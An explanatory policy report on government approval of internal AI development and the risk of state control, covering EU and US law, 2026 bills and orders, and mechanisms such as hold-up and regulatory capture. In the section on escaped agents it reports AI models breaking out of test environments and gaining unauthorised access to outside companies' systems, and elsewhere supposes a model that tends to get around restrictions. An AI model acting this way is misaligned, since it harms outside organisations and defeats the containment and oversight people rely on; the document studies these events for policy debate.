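# Government approval of internal AI development and the risk of state control

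## What would government approval of internal AI development cover, and why do people want it?

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) take effect when a company offers a product to the public. Some lawmakers, campaigners and researchers want governments to step in earlier, before a company trains a powerful model, lets its own staff use it, or has AI systems carry out AI research. An approval gate is a rule that an activity may not begin or continue until a government body permits it. A release gate applies only when a company offers a model to people outside the company, while an internal gate applies to training, use inside the company, or automated AI research.

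Supporters of requiring government approval for internal AI development argue mostly from safety. Critics worry about how a government would use that power. A handful of companies build the strongest models, and an official who can halt their work can also make demands of them. In the extreme case, the government would end up running or owning those companies.

State control means the government's practical ability to direct what a company builds, who may use it and for what, regardless of who owns the company. Nationalization means the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. Ownership doesn't always bring control, since a government can hold shares and leave decisions to the managers. State capture here means the takeover of AI companies by the people who run the state, although political scientists usually use the term for private interests taking over the state. Regulatory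 capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, for instance by approving established firms' models faster than newcomers' models.

### From training to release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. It often starts before the end of the training run, in which the company uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to fit the model to a large body of data. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on its use of several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it.

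The version of an AI system that a company's staff use can differ a good deal from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal system read their private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Those permissions make AI research automation possible, in which AI systems do AI research, including building their successors.

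A government could require permission at four points: before the training run, before internal deployment, before automating AI research, and before release. The first and last are fairly easy to write into law because a large training run has a start date and a release has a launch date. The middle two are harder because a model can gradually go from an experiment to something staff rely on, without anyone deploying it on a particular day. A law covering them therefore needs another trigger, and Kwon and Casper describe two options. A test based on what the system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, follows the risk closely but depends on what the company reports about itself. A limit on the total computing power spent on running the model is easier to verify, but it may catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

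### Five powers a government might hold

Permission is one of several powers that a government could have over this work. From the mildest to the most forceful, they are:

- Disclosure. The company must tell the government what it is doing, and carries on.
- Testing. The company must let officials or outside experts examine the model, but a bad result does not by itself stop the work.
- Objection within a deadline. The company gives notice and waits for a fixed period. If the government has not objected by the end, the company may go ahead.
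- Prior approval. The company may not start until the government says yes, however long that takes.
- An order to stop. The government can halt work that is already under way.

The difference between objection and prior approval matters most for the danger of state control. Under an objection system, a developer can proceed unless an official objects by a deadline, whereas a requirement for prior approval lets an official block the work by doing nothing.

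An order to stop is the most drastic single act on the list, though not necessarily the heaviest daily burden. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026. It would mainly require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A company under such a law might go years without hearing from the department, whereas one that needed a licence for every large training run would deal with its regulator all the time.

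### What existing law misses

Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European frameworks as of January 2026 and found three gaps in how they treat internal deployment. The scope is unclear, so a company can argue that the rules don't cover an internal system. Assessments happen at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Regulators also lack information, because a model used only inside a company produces no customer complaints, press coverage or outside research. Kwon and Casper trace all three gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a firm develops a product before selling it and that the harm comes from the sale.

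The two American state laws in the comparison are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act works with a Code of Practice that companies can sign.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach internal use? | Yes, but one key duty depends on "extensive" internal use, which has no definition | The same, and only for models with some link to New York | Probably, where a company puts a system into service for its own use |
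| When must the company reassess? | Quarterly risk summaries and a yearly review of its safety framework | The same | When capabilities change materially, in the company's own judgement |
| What do regulators get? | Confidential summaries without the underlying test data | The same, plus a register of developers | A high-level safety framework; the detailed model report comes with market entry |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | The duty runs throughout the model's life |

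None of the three requires government approval of internal AI development. New York's register comes closest, because a large developer must file a statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. But the developer only has to disclose information, and the register names developers without listing the systems they run internally.

Kwon and Casper illustrate the gap over timing with an example. A company assesses an internal system in January. Through February it retrains the system a little every day and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, yet no single change was large enough, by the company's own criteria, to require a new disclosure. When the next quarterly summary arrives, officials have no independent way to check it.

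Officials need to know how capable an AI system is to show that the law covers it, but they often have no right to that information until the law applies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Senate, would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which developer to ask.

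European law is the hardest of the three to interpret. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But for general-purpose models, the large multi-use models at issue here, the main trigger is placing the model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that an internal model can meet this test, citing a recital under which a model counts as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They take this reading from Pistillo, who treats the question as open, so the two papers are not independent opinions. The European Commission's guidelines offer some support. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that under them a model can count as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that runs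 part of a public chatbot service would seem to qualify, but a model that only helps to design its successor is a less certain case.

### The escaped agents and the European inquiries

These questions became practical in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

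The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand access to models, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology Commissioner, announced that the Office had begun sending formal requests for information, but she did not name the recipients. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays from that report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the Office had found the documents insufficient. The Office asked, among other things, whether companies run models in environments that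 the models cannot break out of.

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

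It is disputed whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it has two exclusions for research. The first covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper, again following Pistillo, read it narrowly, so that it would protect a model built to study safety, for example, but not one that speeds up commercial development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. It seems the better defence for the companies, since the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that it is enough to put the incidents outside the Act.

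The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This sets out how long a company's duties last for a model covered by the Act, but leaves open which models are covered, a question that is difficult for a model the company never means to release. One such model was central to the Hugging Face breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which gives an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role. If OpenAI's staff already relied on that model in their work, there is a fair argument that it had entered service and that the testing exclusion no longer applied. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in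 testing.

Even if the Commission clearly won, the Act's strongest remedies would do little about a model that is not on any market, because they are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. Incident reporting is also unreliable. According to Soares, OpenAI filed no report on an earlier escape, in May, that involved the software repository RubyGems, although the Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

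### The safety case for an internal gate

Supporters of an internal gate can first point out that nobody had released OpenAI's research model, so a release gate would never have applied to it. But the escapes are weaker evidence for an internal gate than they first appear, because they happened while companies were testing their models, and almost any approval system would require more testing. They most directly support a rule about how securely a company must contain a model during testing. A permit for training or internal use would have helped only if it included such a rule.

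A better argument for requiring approval is that companies can use AI to automate AI research. Suppose a model has a flaw its makers haven't noticed, such as a tendency to get around restrictions. If the company sells the model, customers and outside researchers may find the flaw. If the company uses it to write training code and run experiments, the flaw can affect the next model and the one after that before anyone outside has seen any of them. A test at release comes after all this work. Kwon and Casper make the related point that the choices a company makes during internal deployment determine what it later releases to the public, and when.

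Competition also discourages companies from taking precautions. Air-gapped computers and strict access controls cost money and slow a company down, and the first company to automate its research gains an advantage that may compound. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI labs feel powerless to control the pace. On this view, a company that wants to be careful needs a rule that also binds its rivals.

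None of this yet shows that a government should require prior approval, since it could instead require disclosure and keep the power to order a stop. The case for approval depends on how quickly models improve. Officials who read a quarterly report have time to react if a model improves slowly, but if it can change greatly between two reports, an order to stop may come too late, and the only reliable time to intervene is before the work starts. Much of the argument therefore depends on how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

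### How much AI research is already automated

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision (Associated Press, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, ABC News, 2026). The same month OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were gradually getting "less and less in the loop" on improvements to his company xAI's Grok models.

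These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose that research consists of equal tasks done one after another, and that AI finishes its share instantly. If the share is $s$, the whole job goes $1/(1-s)$ times as fast, which is about 1.35 times at 26% and ten times at 90%. The real speedup could be lower, because people still spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads, or higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. A sceptic who looks at the present share may therefore see a useful but modest gain, while a reader who looks at where the share is heading may be alarmed.

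The choice of measure also matters, because AI can evidently write most of the code without running most of the research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in late 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, a figure that Kwon and Casper cite. A year later, Claude led 26% of research.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Thickstun said experiments in which models train and improve other models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, sees a steady approach to full autonomy in Anthropic's charts and calls the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Both could be right,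 because Thickstun is describing the record so far and Aguirre is describing the trend. The September figures show that automation is substantial and that people still supervise it, but not how soon that supervision will end. Anthropic has not said how close it is to that point.

### Who is asking for a gate

More people called for limits on AI development that autumn, but not all of them wanted companies to need government permission. Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) welcomed a proposal from the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site safety inspectors. Brakel also wanted binding oversight and an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems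 improve themselves and build their successors, and warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return. OpenAI said that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement should depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices", a phrase that leaves open who would make those choices and how.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, came to the subject from a background in civil liberties and limits on government power. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Someone could agree and still think that disclosure or testing would be enough, without government approval.

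Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, went much further with the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the main points of the planned bill, which Khanna summarised for the broadcaster CNBC in September 2026. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that, without human direction, rewrite their basic goals or alter their containment or shutdown controls. Both bans would hold until federal safeguards are in place and an agency approves the activity. A new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models, audit the most advanced ones, write standards for test environments and kill switches, and regulate the chips labs use. Independent auditors would work inside every leading lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised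 system would face criminal penalties.

In the terms used above, this proposal requires prior approval at training and at deployment, along with testing and disclosure. How much work its ban would stop depends on how "recursive self-improvement" is defined. The Associated Press found that some AI companies use the term for any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. The broad definition would cover work that Anthropic and OpenAI already do every day, while the narrow one might not yet cover anything. If the final text leaves the definition to the new agency, the agency will decide whether the leading labs may continue their ordinary research.

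Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a rival bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because that ban is permanent, officials could not approve the banned work. Khanna's ban, by contrast, would end when an agency decides to lift it, and every leading lab would want that decision from the agency.

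## How can the power to approve become the power to control?

Critics of approval gates argue that officials who decide whether a lab may continue its research may be tempted to ask for something in return. A company that can't work without approval will try to please the officials who grant it, and over time that habit could grow into state control, even if nobody in government plans to take over the industry.

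The argument has six parts: dependence on permission, vague standards, hold-up, widening grounds for refusal, privileged state access to models, and self-censorship. Some can fail without undermining the rest, so it matters what conditions each one depends on.

### Dependence and vague standards

Officials can use approval to control a company only if the company depends on it. A company depends on permission when the work is valuable, when it can't do the work elsewhere, and when officials would catch it working without approval. Some proposals would make this dependence nearly total. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight could amass the advanced chips that frontier training needs, so a company that fell out with its regulator could lose its future models as well as its current one. An approval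 requirement does little for safety if companies can easily evade it, but making it hard to evade also gives officials a great deal of bargaining power.

To turn approval into control, officials also need room to refuse for reasons they would rather not give. For example, the Cleveland suburb of Lakewood let its mayor grant or deny yearly permits for newspaper racks on public property and add any terms the mayor thought "necessary and reasonable". In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held those provisions unconstitutional. It reasoned that without written standards, a court can hardly tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one, because the official can find a respectable reason afterwards. The mayor had to state reasons for a refusal, but the majority thought that was no substitute for standards. Although the ruling protects speech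 in particular, a bad motive is about as hard to prove in any permit system.

American AI policy in 2026 was often vague in this way. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, set up a nominally voluntary review of powerful models before release, with a classified threshold for which models it covered. Writing about a leaked draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned that letting officials help choose "trusted partners" for early access, through a classified benchmark, would give them a way to pick winners and losers, but judged the risk worth taking. In October the administration had not yet published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covered as still unresolved.

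Some secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed public test for hacking ability might help attackers. But a vague or secret standard gives officials leverage only if nobody independent can check whether a refusal followed from it.

### Asking for something else

Hold-up is the use of the power to delay or refuse permission in order to extract something unrelated to the reason permission is required. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why this works in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of a 14.9-acre site in Florida and offered to give up development rights over most of the rest. The local water district refused the permit because he would neither cut the project to one acre nor pay for improvements to public wetlands several miles away. The majority reasoned that an applicant is likely to agree to a demand, "no matter how unreasonable,"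 as long as the permit is worth more than what officials want for it. The Court therefore requires a demand for property or money to be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportional to it.

The same test helps separate hold-up from ordinary regulation of AI. An official's demand that a lab seal its test environment before running a new agent addresses the danger the permit exists for, but a demand that the lab drop a lawsuit does not.

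It is harder to establish how often officials do this. *Deals and Delays*, by Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers, used World Bank surveys of companies and found that firms facing demands for bribes waited about 1.5 times as long for a construction permit, operating licence or electrical connection as firms that faced none. The pattern held across different applications by the same firm. This is consistent with some officials stalling on purpose, but the study could not establish causation, and a long wait may simply give officials more chances to ask for a bribe. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, by Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), provides stronger evidence of intent. It found that driving examiners in India failed applicants arbitrarily, and that applicants paid agents to bribe the examiners.

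Both studies deal with petty bribery, and a hold-up of an American AI company would more likely be about politics than cash. A closer parallel is a lawsuit by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun lobby, against Maria Vullo, formerly New York's financial regulator. According to JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024), the NRA alleged that Vullo told the insurance market Lloyd's of London that enforcement would target only syndicates with ties to the NRA, while others could keep selling similar policies. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out that the Court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the case shows what such pressure would look like but doesn't prove that it happened.

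### The price of sixty days

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that delay costs a company $40 million a day and that an official can delay approval for 60 days. Waiting would then cost the company $2.4 billion, so it would save money by giving in to any demand that costs it less. A shorter delay would lower that limit in proportion.

| What limits the official | Days of delay | Ceiling on the concession |
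|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | $2.4 billion |
| A court that can lift the block after 20 days | 20 | $800 million |
| A 14-day decision deadline | 14 | $560 million |
| The deadline and the court, if the official refuses on day 14 | 34 | $1.36 billion |

The last row is included because an official can still refuse an application when there is a decision deadline. The deadline only prevents the official from delaying a decision indefinitely, since an undecided application counts as approved once it passes. A company refused on the fourteenth day would still need the 20 days in court.

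Time limits also do much less against cheap demands than against expensive ones. Changing how a chatbot answers questions about federal policy might cost its maker $5 million. If delay costs the company $40 million a day, an official could make conceding worthwhile by threatening a delay of only three hours, and no realistic deadline is that short. The demands that should worry voters most may be among the cheapest to meet, which is a reason to restrict what officials may ask for as well as how long they may take.

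The calculation assumes that the company believes the threat. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the official would hold out for 60 days, the first ceiling falls to $600 million. The daily cost of delay also varies, and a week that would be harmless in a quiet month may be ruinous just after a rival's launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted in July that two of the leading companies were about to sell shares to the public, a moment when an unexplained block could cost far more than the lost sales.

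When a company and officials deal with each other repeatedly, giving in once may invite another demand, so the company has a reason to refuse even when conceding would do it less harm this time. Officials may also hold back from making demands if they need the company's help later or fear that it will go to the press. Publicity protects a company only if it dares to complain and the public can understand the complaint.

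Companies also have leverage. Chatham House says the review period in Executive Order 14409 reportedly fell from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in a dispute, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The company sued, and a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", but in April an appeals court declined to lift it entirely (Tom's Hardware recounts these events in *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*). A large lab can evidently refuse the government, though a smaller one might not survive the consequences.

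### How the power grows

A one-time concession, even a huge one, leaves a company's managers in charge afterward. State control requires lasting concessions, such as a veto over customers or a say in what the company trains next. The US government obtained a lasting concession when it required a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker.

The government can also add conditions for approval over time. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, imagines an approval process that at first requires a company to show that its model won't help users build cyber weapons, and under a later administration also requires it to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy. This can happen only if the law leaves the grounds for refusal open and each new condition seems too small to fight over.

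The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said that no single American measure of 2026 creates a licensing regime, "but together they amount to one". In late June OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Three weeks later CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were choosing who would get access to future models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC cited two unnamed people, and a White House official told it that the government does not approve private companies' releases. If the report is right, a safety review had expanded within weeks to give the government a say in who could use the companies' models.

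Reviewers also need access to the models they review. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that under Executive Order 14409, the government would preview covered models before any other partner. This early access becomes a means of control if officials can use a model for their own purposes or make others wait while they do. The leaked draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein describe assigned the benchmarking to the National Security Agency, which defends American networks and also spies on foreign ones. Such an agency might find a model useful for its own operations and prefer that nobody else had it. Strictly separating the people who test a model from those who would like to use it would remove most of this danger.

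Self-censorship may be the most troubling link between approval and control because it doesn't require officials to do anything wrong. The newspaper in *Lakewood* had to reapply every year, and the U.S. Supreme Court thought it could easily feel pressure to endorse the mayor, or to stop criticising him, in the hope of a quick and favourable decision. Applicants can feel this pressure whenever they must apply repeatedly and believe the official remembers criticism. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) raises the same concern about AI firms, whose next product would always be at risk.

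Such control is also very hard to observe. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) found AI companies and the government praising each other's cooperation in July while a scramble went on behind the scenes, with export control threats and agencies that were sometimes at odds. The companies may have been afraid to complain or glad to have got their models out, and the public statements would read the same in either case.

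### Internal gates and release gates

Most of these examples involve releases. An internal gate would probably give officials more leverage, partly because they would use it more often. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by the "privileged tasks" they do, among them AI research, machine learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models and maintaining core infrastructure. Requiring approval for every model that does such work would cover most of a lab's daily activity. Because internal systems change continuously, the company might need a new decision whenever it retrained a model or gave it new tools.

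Refusals would also be nearly invisible to outsiders. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in June, customers lost access and the dispute immediately made the news. If officials stopped a lab's own researchers from using a new model, no customer would notice. The lack of outside signals that Kwon and Casper describe would also weaken a lab's complaints about its regulator. To make its case publicly, the lab might have to reveal its research to rivals, while officials could classify their own evidence.

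The state would also learn of new capabilities early, perhaps months before release, when only the lab's own staff knew of them. An official who wanted to steer a model towards military or intelligence work would find it easier at that stage than after the company had promised the model to customers. A refusal would have longer-lasting effects, because the lab would lose the model's help in building its successors as well as its immediate work.

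Several things limit the leverage officials gain from approving internal development. Delaying an unreleased model costs the company no immediate sales, and it can go on selling its older models. If the approval requirement delays every lab it covers equally, none of them falls behind the others. The secrecy that would hide an official's abuse would also help a company hide evasion, and a lab that can call a deployment an experiment depends less on permission. Officials who mainly want to influence what the public reads would gain more from the power to approve public releases.

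Which gate gives officials more leverage depends on how many decisions they make and how much each is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delay costs a lab $40 million a day for a release and $10 million a day for an internal deployment, and that officials can take 14 days over each decision. One release then gives them leverage worth up to $560 million, and one internal decision up to $140 million. Over a year, though, four releases come to $2.24 billion, while two dozen internal decisions, one after another, come to $3.36 billion. On these numbers, officials would get more from the release gate for a single large demand and more from the internal gate for steady influence. If automating AI research becomes the main way that labs compete, the daily cost of an internal delay will rise and the release gate will lose its advantage even for a single demand.

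Choosing a release gate instead would leave internal use untouched and could also delay outside scrutiny. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said, in remarks reproduced by the advocacy group Encode, that barriers to release would lengthen the period in which a company has an advanced model that the public and independent experts can't examine.

### From Howard to the James Madison Institute

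Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against licensing AI development in July 2023, before any of these events. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) criticised a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and raised the possibility of licences for developing them. Howard's premise was that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, so a regulator who insists on safety must keep most people away from the full model and let them use only a restricted service. A few companies would keep the full version and use it to build better models faster than outsiders could, and newcomers would need permission to compete. An unelected licensing board would oversee them all, making it "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

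Howard mainly feared that power would become concentrated, in companies at least as much as in the state, but also predicted that people who crave power would seek posts in the government departments that make these decisions. Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave development alone, arguing that a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. The escapes of 2026 make that distinction harder to maintain, because they happened during testing, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that a model with tools and a network connection is already in use, but internal deployment would then count as use too, and a rule against regulating development would not protect it.

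*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names both AI companies and the industries that AI threatens, including education, healthcare, finance, law and the media, as groups that might want to influence a central regulator. On that view, anyone with something to lose from a new model would have a reason to try to capture the body that approves it.

Loesel wrote in May 2026 for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. By then the White House was considering a review of models before release, and the danger had moved to the administration itself. Loesel's mechanism is simpler than Howard's. If a company can't earn revenue without government approval, an administration can extract concessions, and a later one can extract worse. The main evidence is China, where a registration requirement for AI services grew into a licensing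 regime with ideological conditions. The example shows that a registration rule can grow in this way, but China already censored what its citizens could read, so it is weak evidence of how likely this is where courts and newspapers are independent. It does not support Loesel's claim that such a power will "inevitably" become a political tool.

The argument also needs adjusting before it applies to approval of internal development, where the company is waiting for a research tool rather than revenue. The company still depends on officials, but what they can extract from it will vary with how much the tool matters.

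Loesel's alternative is voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office in the Commerce Department, similar to what Ball and Frazier (2026) had proposed two days earlier in *Kicking the Tires*. That option looked less safe the following month, after the June order to Anthropic. Officials had first asked the company to hold back its models and failed to persuade it, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A government that has other powers to use can evidently make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse.

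In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes formal pre-approval but concludes that informal pre-approval may be worse. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, with some due process and oversight by Congress. Londoño says the White House had none of those constraints in its dealings with AI companies. If so, a new approval law should be compared with the pressure that officials can already apply, and a law with clear limits might reduce that pressure.

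### Lack of skill and lack of will

Officials who can barely evaluate a model may seem unlikely to end up running the company that built it. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and says that is too little to assess models systematically. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* doubts that any government programme could certify a model as safe when the model's own developers can't predict its failures.

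The objection works well against government direction of a research programme, which takes people who understand the research. The government would have to hire them or leave the lab's managers in place. Blocking research takes no such skill, and neither does asking for a favour in return for approval. A shortage of reviewers can increase the government's leverage, because it lengthens the queue and makes a deliberate delay look like an ordinary backlog. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and question whether CAISI could review them all.

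A stronger objection is that the government does not want this control, though that holds only as long as the reluctance lasts. Trump postponed a version of the executive order in May, saying it might hinder America's lead over China, and one source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". The version signed in June said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the same administration was restricting who could use Anthropic's models. This suggests that officials' present reluctance is a poor safeguard, and a power created by statute would pass to successors who may not share that reluctance.

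### Regulatory capture

The fear of state control looks misplaced if the companies end up controlling the regulator. The economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds AI especially prone to this because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The postponement in May fits the theory. It followed a phone call to Trump from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who reportedly told him the industry feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

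In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues compared Stigler's theory with what they call the tollbooth view, in which officials create permits so that they can charge for them, even if the industry ends up worse off. They studied the rules for starting a company in 85 countries. Countries with heavier rules had much more corruption, but not better products, less pollution or more competition. Countries whose governments faced more constraints had lighter rules, even after adjusting for income. Djankov and colleagues concluded that the evidence favored the tollbooth view.

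The result is suggestive at most for a handful of very rich AI labs, because the study followed a standard small firm with 5 to 50 employees and left out industry-specific requirements. Small firms also lack the access to top officials that these labs have. The finding about constrained governments probably applies best to AI labs, since it concerns the officials rather than the applicants.

The events of 2026 don't settle the question of capture either. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of models, including for automated research. This could be read as evidence of capture, with an established firm asking for rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. But two days later the government restricted that firm's models, which a captured regulator would be unlikely to do.

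Regulatory capture and state control can also support each other. An approval requirement that keeps newcomers out makes the established labs more profitable, which gives them a reason to put up with officials' demands. Officials may also find a few grateful companies easier to deal with than many struggling ones. State control could then grow with the companies' consent, without the lobbying and public complaints that might otherwise have checked it.

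## What happened when the US government restricted frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government held up the newest models of two leading labs, using a legal order against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to get permission before using or releasing a model. The case partly tests whether giving the government power to approve AI models leads to state control.

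### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic restricted its own model first. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In early April, Anthropic released it to a few key institutions so that they could prepare for a general release. Anthropic chose the participants through an initiative called Project Glasswing. Companies had limited their own releases before. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about disinformation, according to RUSI.

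By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before they went on sale, according to a New York Times report summarised in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials preferred a weaker system, in which the government would see new models first but couldn't block them. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that President Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, and signed a narrower one on 2 June.

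The narrower one was Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities, with these main terms:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". The threshold comes from a classified test of cyber capabilities.
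- Developers can ask whether a model they are still developing will count.
- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days came before the release to partners, so a developer that took part fully might wait up to a month and then wait again while the partners used the model. The order set no penalty for not taking part and no consequence for a bad result.

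Under Section 3(c), Section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. Because the list includes development, the disclaimer covers approval requirements for internal development as well as for release. But it only limits what officials can do under Section 3. Section 5 left every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

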